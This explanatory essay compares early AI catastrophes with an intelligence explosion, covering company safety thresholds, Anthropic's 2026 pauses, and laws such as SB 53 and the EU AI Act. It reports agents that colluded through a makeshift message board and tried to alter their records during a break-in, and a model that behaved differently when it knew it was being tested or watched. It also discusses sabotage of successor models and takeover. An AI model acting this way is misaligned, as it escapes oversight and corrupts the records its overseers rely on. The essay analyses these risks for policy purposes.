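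Gradual disempowerment deserves its own category because it involves no attack to detect, could happen even if every AI obeyed its user, and would not show up in a test of any single model. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking society as a whole instead, including the share of income that goes to wages, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether elections still change what governments do.

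## How either event could cause, prevent or worsen the other

An early AI catastrophe and an intelligence explosion could happen within a few years of each other, and each could make the other more or less likely. Chalmers counted disasters among the "defeaters" that could keep AI from creating better AI. A disaster might also frighten people into slowing AI down. Fear of an intelligence explosion could start a war before one began, and an actual intelligence explosion could make pandemics and wars more likely.

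### How a disaster could stop or delay an explosion

An intelligence explosion needs chips, electricity, laboratories, money and governments that let it continue. A disaster could take away any of these. For example, a war could shut down the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security by Hendrycks and colleagues, raises concerns about this dependence on Taiwan. If the stock of chips would otherwise have kept growing 3.3-fold a year, losing two years of growth would leave companies with about one eleventh of the chips they would have had (3.3² is about 11).

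That might not prevent an explosion, because the software loop can run on existing chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them on the computers it already has. The estimate divides the roughly 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) that these computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but even 2 million would be far more than the few thousand researchers at the leading companies. A war that destroyed chip factories just before AI reached this level might therefore come too late to stop an explosion, unless it also destroyed data centres or cut off their power.

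A pandemic would leave AI chips intact. It could kill researchers or keep them at home, but AI systems don't fall ill, so the more of the research AI did, the less an outbreak would slow it. Governments struggling with a pandemic would also have less time to supervise AI companies.

Funding may be easier to disrupt. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are investing a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If a disaster caused a deep recession, investors might no longer fund this spending. A war could instead increase funding, because governments spend heavily on technologies that might help them win. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would do so first.

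Most disasters would delay an intelligence explosion without ruling it out. Researchers in many countries know how to build AI, and survivors could resume the work once they had the means. A disaster would prevent an explosion permanently only if it caused a lasting collapse or led every major power to maintain a ban.

### Whether a disaster would work as a warning

A warning shot (a harmful but survivable AI incident) would reduce the risk from superintelligence only if people found out that AI was responsible, concluded that more capable AI could do worse, and agreed on measures that would work against more capable AI. They would have to do all this before an intelligence explosion left them too little time.

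Some past shocks led to useful action. The first internet worm, in 1988, did far more damage than its author intended. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, it stunned the US Defense Department's research agency and led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals that caused it. Governments already had a way to negotiate because they had adopted a framework treaty shortly before the report appeared.

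A shock can also make people act on facts they already knew. Many Americans had heard about Soviet advances in science before the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, but the launch prompted them to act. By 1959, the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. AI Impacts, which has collected warning signs from industries such as nuclear power and virus research, describes a "Sputnik moment" as an event that makes people collectively say they need to do something. Americans responded to Sputnik by competing harder. If an AI attack showed how powerful AI had become, governments might likewise decide they needed more of it.

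People missed other warnings or drew the wrong lesson from them. Governments missed early signs of COVID-19. After the Chernobyl accident, many people lost trust in nuclear power and paid less attention to how badly the Soviet authorities had run the plant. People might not recognize an AI-aided pandemic as an AI disaster if investigators never learned how the attackers had designed the virus.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the more fundamental objection that an AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake and give people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker AI and won't clearly show that superintelligence is dangerous. After an AI-aided attack with a virus, for example, governments might require better filters for biology questions without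 restricting automated AI research.

This objection is strongest if no AI falls between clumsy and unbeatable. Sotala's scenarios include AIs that attack because they have rivals, even though they expect to lose. People would learn more about superintelligence from a failed attack of this kind than from a terrorist attack aided by a chatbot, because the AI would have been pursuing its own goals.

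The agent incidents of 2026 suggest that a useful warning may not require a disaster. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Australia is planning a regulator. These are substantial responses to incidents that killed nobody, and some people who have worked on AI risk for years say that public concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026.

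But most of the measures address the kind of failure that had just happened. Better monitoring and penalties for break-ins make agents safer without limiting how much AI research companies hand over to AI, and Anthropic was handing over more of its research during the same months. People also seem able to get used to such incidents. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases, most with no known harm, in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. When problems are that common, it is hard to tell which one should count as a warning.

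Governments could make a useful response more likely by deciding in advance what would trigger it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a clear sign that an explosion has begun, such as AI automating half of the work of machine learning researchers. A government with a trigger and a plan would not need to work out its response during a disaster. Waiting for a disaster would also be unwise, because it would kill people and might still not lead to a useful response.

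### How the prospect of an explosion could start a war

Suppose the United States learns that a Chinese laboratory has handed most of its research to AI and is making a year's progress every month. China may gain a decisive strategic advantage if the laboratory succeeds, and the AI may threaten Americans too if the laboratory loses control of it. American officials might therefore see waiting as dangerous in either case, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about an American laboratory.

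In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's project that seems likely to lead to domination. States might start with cyber attacks and move on to missile strikes on data centres if the cyber attacks failed. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because no state would gain from a project that its rivals would destroy. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would attack a project before anyone had used the resulting AI as a weapon, whereas the Cold War doctrine relied on the threat of retaliation after a nuclear attack.

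The decision to strike depends on what officials believe. Suppose a government regards domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 40. If a strike would certainly stop the rival, the government does better to strike once it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the rival is about to dominate the world. If a strike would work only half the time, it has to be more than 80% sure. These thresholds would be the same even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, so two countries could fight a catastrophic war over a feedback loop that would have stopped by itself.

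AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would often get these estimates wrong. American spies might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a real breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a model that needed much less money and equipment than leading American models, so counting chips and data centres would have given little warning.

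Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and a fast takeoff might be over before they understood what they had seen. Their spying could raise tensions, because the information needed to judge a rival's progress is also useful for copying it. AI Frontiers describes how this uncertainty could make each side want to attack first. A government that thinks its rival is likely to strike may try to strike before it does, and the rival can reason the same way.

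Making AI projects harder to sabotage might not help. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours cyber sabotage partly because it is less destructive than missiles. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if laboratories became very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes. It also expects deterrence to slow AI progress only temporarily.

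Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects even without MAIM. MAIM is meant to turn that temptation into a more stable arrangement. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation. States can keep to an agreed limit only if they can tell when someone has crossed it.

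Another approach is to make states less afraid of falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. They propose reducing this fear by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In the example above, if a government thought it could survive its rival's lead with a loss of 30, it would never see a war with a loss of 40 as worthwhile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience would work only if the lead were survivable, and it might not be in a full intelligence explosion.

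A war of this kind would be an early AI catastrophe caused by the expectation of an explosion. It could also delay the explosion by destroying chip factories and data centres. MAIM relies on a limited version of this effect to set back a dangerous project without starting a larger war.

### How an explosion could multiply older dangers

Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers, published their paper in September 2026. The group includes modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan notes that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and some tentative extrapolations suggest that it could carry out projects lasting months by mid-2028.

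The paper estimates that if AI did all the research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This assumes that r, the strength of the software loop, stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and that nothing else slowed progress. The range comes from the central estimates in studies of three areas of AI research.

That result depends on an average λ of 1.4, which is surprisingly high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work, which Chan and colleagues mention, should keep λ below 1. If λ were 0.6 and r were unchanged, progress would take about three years to become ten times faster. The estimate also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

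Chan and colleagues sort the risks into three groups, one of which is that AI abilities grow faster than society can adapt. Biological and cyber attacks, lost jobs and uncontrolled AI would arrive sooner, and defences might not keep up. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

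Suppose it takes two years to design a dangerous virus, one year to design a vaccine and another year to make and distribute it. Attackers and defenders would each need 24 months. If AI made design ten times faster but did not speed up manufacturing or distribution, the attackers would need about two and a half months and the defenders about thirteen. In cybersecurity the gap might be smaller, because AI can speed up both attacks and repairs.

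Other risks arise if people lose oversight of AI research. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skills to fix them. A misaligned AI that helped build its successor could pass on its own goals or hide a flaw in it. In the Hugging Face break-in, which shows a small part of this danger, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter their records.

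The last group concerns checks on power. These work only while nobody is far ahead of everyone else, as Hanson also argued. An intelligence explosion could turn a small military lead into a decisive one. A few people with secret access to the best AI might use it to influence officials, and a ruler who had automated the government's work would need less support from other people.

The paper qualifies its claims about how likely all this is. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it did at most other things, which would give people more time. New technologies would still need experiments, materials and permits. AI could also speed up safety research, and if many countries had similar systems, none might gain a decisive lead. The paper recommends that governments find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to slow it, and prepare for the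 consequences. But it warns that if the power to slow research were badly designed, a government could use it against every company except one it favoured.

Many of the dangers in the paper's first group already exist. A terrorist attack during an intelligence explosion might use the same kind of virus as an attack today, but people would have less time to prepare. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add new weapons to these dangers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Insect-sized armed drones, one for each person on Earth, would roughly fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so a country could build them in secret. Automated factories could multiply nuclear arsenals. Effective missile defences would let a nuclear power attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the defences were ready.

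MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such developments to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. They also think new technology, such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, could reduce the risk. Whether an intelligence explosion makes the world safer from pandemics therefore depends partly on which inventions come first and how quickly people adopt them.

### Which challenges come too early to leave to superintelligence

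There is an argument for working only on alignment now and leaving most of these dangers until later. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, it can solve them better than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some problems. For instance, there is little point in spending years searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. The paper also says that advanced nanotechnology will probably come late enough for most of the preparation to wait.

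A danger may arrive before the AI that could deal with it. AI might help people make new weapons or spread convincing falsehoods before it could help much against either. A small group could also use AI well below superintelligence to seize a country. That group might then control superintelligence once it existed, so others couldn't use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come earlier than an AI takeover, because seizing power would be easier for an AI with help from people who already had some.

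In other cases, the chance to prevent a late danger comes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn about AI before making decisions about it. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. If the United States and China each feared losing, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side had superintelligence, it would have no reason to share. An early agreement could also reduce the temptation to strike first, provided each side believed the other would keep it.

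One of their proposals shows how these aims can conflict. They suggest that starting an explosion earlier could spread it over a longer period and lower its peak speed. Institutions would then have more time during the explosion, but the world would have fewer years before it to learn from warnings or negotiate the agreements that have to come first.

### Why the two probabilities don't simply add up

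Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an early AI catastrophe and a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by an intelligence explosion. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the sum, 20%, only if the two can't both happen. If they are independent, it is 19%, because both would happen in 1% of cases.

A race between states could make both catastrophes more likely. Suppose the chance of a race is one in three, and each catastrophe has a 20% chance with a race and a 5% chance without one. Each then has a 10% chance overall. A forecaster might also count the same war in both estimates, since it would come before an intelligence explosion but happen only because people expected one.

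| How the two are connected | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Either one rules out the other | 0% | 20% |
| They are unrelated | 1% | 19% |
| A race makes both more likely | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| The same war makes up 3 points of each estimate | At least 3% | At most 17% |

The totals differ very little, but the connections matter more when people try to reduce the risk. If governments prevented the race, each chance would fall from 10% to 5%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 18.5% to about 9.8%. An official responsible for only one of the two risks would overlook half of the benefit. An early catastrophe would lower the chance of a catastrophic intelligence explosion if it destroyed data centres or led to an effective ban, but raise it if it weakened governments or set off a race.

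In his 2023 guesses, Christiano put each kind of bad outcome in only one category, so none was counted twice. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He added 9% for cases in which most people died for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of building powerful AI or in the rapid changes soon afterwards. Another 15% covered other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia. The total was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that made human labour obsolete.

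Christiano put the chance that most people would die in those ten years at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. The deaths from other causes don't fit either half of the usual division. They would come too late to count as an early AI catastrophe, because AI would probably be doing most AI research by then, and Christiano wouldn't describe them as deaths "from AI". He warned that his numbers were only best guesses and changed from day to day.

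Although the categories are separate, making an AI takeover impossible would leave Christiano's total above the 24% that comes from other dangers, because the world would then also face those dangers in the cases where AI would have taken over. If they were as likely in those cases as in the rest, the total would fall from 46% to about 31% (24% divided by 78%). It could be higher if the AI that people had made safe from takeover also obeyed leaders who wanted to start a war.

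## How companies, laws and researchers divide their effort between the two

Reducing one of these dangers can leave the other unchanged or increase it, so companies and governments have to decide how much to do about each. The leading AI companies explain part of their decision in safety policies, which describe dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. Some of these abilities would help people or AI agents cause an early AI catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. Others would let AI speed up AI research.

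### Thresholds for harm and for acceleration

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the new version sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic has to maintain at least its current protections, which include classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, limits on access, and security against theft. The policy also covers "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how developers train or use its successors.

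It has no threshold for cyber attacks. Earlier versions listed them only as a capability to keep assessing, and the rewrite removed that listing a few months before most of the agent break-ins of 2026.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level for biology if it meaningfully helps novices make a known threat. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research.

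| Company | Harms with their own threshold | Threshold for AI research | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage | Two years' progress in one year, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up | Pursuing the safety goals the company has published |
| OpenAI, High | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks | As much help as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
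| OpenAI, Critical | The same, at a more dangerous level | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halting development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or AI that could replace any Google team working on AI at a similar cost | Stronger security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |

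A company can test a finished model for most of the harms before releasing it, for example by asking it to solve laboratory problems or break into a practice network. Such tests are becoming less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

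No comparable test of a single model can show that AI research has accelerated. A company has to compare several generations of models, then estimate how fast they would have improved without AI's help. The companies' thresholds also measure different things. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of progress in AI abilities, not in its researchers' productivity. OpenAI's High level is closer to a measure of productivity. If AI let every engineer at a company write code four times faster but sped up overall progress by only 30%, the company might reach OpenAI's High level and still be far from Anthropic's threshold.

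OpenAI's Critical level requires progress about five times as fast as in 2024. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic is near Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines, but the same rate of progress could require one company to act while another is free to continue.

Each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its thresholds, and competition weakens the safeguards that crossing them should trigger. OpenAI has said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would stop development if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. The 2026 version dropped this because, Anthropic said, a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical of the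 change, but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make promises it would not keep.

### Why Anthropic relied on expected progress

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy allows a company to meet the threshold with a single model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic's newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that, but Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in its pace of progress.

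AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more people or buying more chips would not be enough. Anthropic must then think the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Expected acceleration matters because test results arrive long after the research that produced them. Suppose AI starts to double the pace of research in January. The new methods go into a model that finishes training in April, and the company waits for another model in July to confirm that the first wasn't a fluke. By July the company has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace, and its AI may already be helping to design the next model. A rule that required observed acceleration would apply only after all of this had happened.

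Anthropic warned investors in the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened to it before.

The observed figures were also very close to the threshold. Using the unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, just 0.03 below the threshold, and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed it by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The models would have kept improving during any wait for certainty.

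But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Readers can therefore see little of the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion.

Under the old policy, crossing an important threshold could have required very expensive precautions or a pause. Williams and Freund note that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic now has a reason to be more open, but the declaration forces it to do less.

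Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. One plan, which mainly addresses misuse, was for its own testers to find more ways past its filters than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with outsiders' attempts to get past its biological weapons filters.

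### The announcement of 30 November

Less than three weeks after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it he announced several delays together, though they affect different dangers.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse filters. Amodei wrote that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had become better at finding holes in its biological weapons filters by meeting the October goal, but it still had to close them. The pause addresses early harm, because an attacker can't use a model Anthropic hasn't released. It doesn't slow an intelligence explosion as long as Anthropic's staff can use the unreleased model for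 research.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make future models more capable, though it can still use the model immediately for alignment, security and safety work. The wait addresses acceleration but would not stop an attacker, who could use a newly released model on the first day. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he thinks even a short wait is useful because it keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

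A waiting period limits how many generations of AI can build on one another in a year. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations, and a 90-day wait about four. A 14-day wait makes little difference today because training takes much longer than that, but it would matter more if AI made training very fast.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project predict that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and for the longer wait the researchers generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and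 covers every small improvement to a model.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Some news reports conflated this delay with the release pause, which has no fixed end. Lifland estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and researchers can use the resulting methods in the training run.

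The training delay can be useful even if the postponement is short, because Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment. The Straits Times reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to move over 100 more. If this work makes the new model harder to steal and better aligned, the benefit will last much longer than three days.

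Amodei also described how Anthropic limited its internal use of one frontier model while staff tested it and strengthened their monitoring. Such limits address both dangers: they make it less likely that an agent will break out and attack someone else's systems, and they give people a chance to find faults in a model before it helps build its successor.

Outsiders have little way to confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and so can start before the 14 days are over. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one large training run and would have spent those weeks refining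 the results anyway.

Anthropic's prospectus is somewhat reassuring because a company can face legal action for false statements to investors. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus had already mentioned a training delay of "more than a month" in October. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could also check whether it keeps to the 14 days. Anthropic has promised them roughly the same access as employees, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not fully delivered on this promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

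Lifland welcomes the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. If he is right, Anthropic's 14 days are useful mainly as practice. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so he wants it to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international agreement.

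### What the laws cover

California and the European Union have drawn on company policies like Anthropic's to regulate advanced AI. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far below the scale of a global catastrophe.

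The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

Faster AI research is not on this list. If a company's AI made its research ten times faster, the speedup would meet the law's definition only if it would foreseeably contribute to one of the listed incidents. The law does cover the use of models inside companies. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from such use and send the state summaries of their assessments, usually every three months. California might therefore learn that an internal model could escape, but not how fast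 the model was improving its successors.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition, which covers "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including serious harm that can spread widely and affects public health, safety or society. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

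The code comes closer than SB 53 to covering an intelligence explosion. Its description of loss of control includes risks from AI that creates or improves other AI models by itself. When companies that follow the code look for systemic risks, they must also consider whether a model can automate AI research, but the code doesn't limit how fast their research can go.

The AI Act also has a gap at the stage where an intelligence explosion would probably begin, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. According to an explanatory passage, a company's own model may not count as being on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company might argue that this describes a model it uses only to design the next one. The law would clearly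 apply once the company sold the next model, but the research would already have happened.

Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal duties. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in addition to its own policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another they actually use. The separation matters because California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but Anthropic's own policy is voluntary.

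Amodei's proposals would close some of these gaps. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, not only when they release it. The government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and a qualified agency could lengthen the waiting period. Lifland supports most of this but would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. He doubts anyone can yet judge reliably whether a company has made a particular model safe enough.

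### Whether superintelligence deserves priority

All of these measures assume that an intelligence explosion is likely enough to prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue for treating AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps that each take time. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

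Narayanan and Kapoor take catastrophic misuse and accidents seriously, but want governments to respond mainly with resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. An email system, for example, can block a fraudulent message without knowing which AI wrote it. They oppose drastic measures designed to control superintelligence because these would do real damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. If a government allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI, it would concentrate power in them, and a flaw in one of their models could affect everyone who relied on it.

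In its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval. It also rejected the idea of a fixed limit on the speed of AI progress, and argued that monitoring and restricting AI would not be enough if the AI was misaligned and much more capable than people.

The two sides' predictions about adoption matter less for an intelligence explosion than for the wider economy. Hospitals and law firms could take decades to change how they work, but an explosion needs only one AI company to hand its research to AI. Claude leads a rapidly rising share of Anthropic's research, which shows how fast an AI company can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for dangers that depend on many organisations adopting AI, such as a shared flaw in several countries' power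 grids.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later found more agreement with members of the AI Futures Project than their first exchange suggested. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much more general systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent, that alignment was unsolved, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should watch for one. Much of their remaining disagreement is about timing and how far to restrict AI before anyone knows who is right.

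Another objection is that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harm AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made this argument and added that such talk suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about existential risk but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people remained more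 concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

This is good evidence that concern about one risk doesn't have to reduce concern about another. But participants read only a few headlines, while regulators and journalists decide what to work on over years. A government office with ten specialists can't assign all of them to both bias and superintelligence, even if voters care about both. The experiment also compared existential risk with everyday harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs, so it didn't test whether fear of superintelligence takes attention from early AI catastrophes, such as AI-aided pandemics.

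Researchers' priorities are also hard to assign to just one of the two risks. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics tended to be more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

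The interviews show that the concern extends well beyond a few forecasters, but 25 people can't represent the whole field. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 80% would be compatible with a true figure of about 59% to 93%. The researchers could also name several risks as severe and urgent, so we can't tell from the result how many of them would move money from preventing pandemics to preventing an intelligence explosion.

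Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that companies must not cross, but almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will learn less about acceleration from the models they can buy and will depend more on reports from inside the companies.

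### Measures against one danger or both

Some precautions work against only one danger because they block something the other doesn't need. An attacker needs access to a model, dangerous materials and a vulnerable target, while an intelligence explosion needs AI that a company can use for its own research. Other precautions work against both because they make models harder to steal, easier to correct or easier for outsiders to observe.

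| Measure | Effect on early AI catastrophe | Effect on a dangerous intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters and release pauses | Make attacks harder | Little, if research continues inside the company |
| Manual controls for power grids and weapons | Limit accidents and escalation | Little, unless AI tries to seize those systems |
| Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks | Make biological attacks harder or less deadly | Also remove one weapon a hostile AI might use |
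| Waiting periods and limits on research computing | Little against models that already exist | Slow the feedback loop |
| Security for model weights | Keeps attackers from running a stolen model without filters | Keeps a rival from gaining years of progress by theft |
| Monitoring agents inside companies | Helps staff stop break-ins sooner | Helps staff notice if AI sabotages its successor |
| Outside evaluators and incident reports | Reveal dangerous abilities and accidents | Reveal how fast companies are automating research |
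| Better alignment | Prevents some agent accidents, but not misuse | Reduces the chance of an AI takeover |

Securing model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) probably helps most clearly against both risks. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's filters. A rival state could use a stolen copy to automate its own research, which would make a race more likely and a waiting period less useful. Anthropic used its training delay partly to build computing systems that protect the weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

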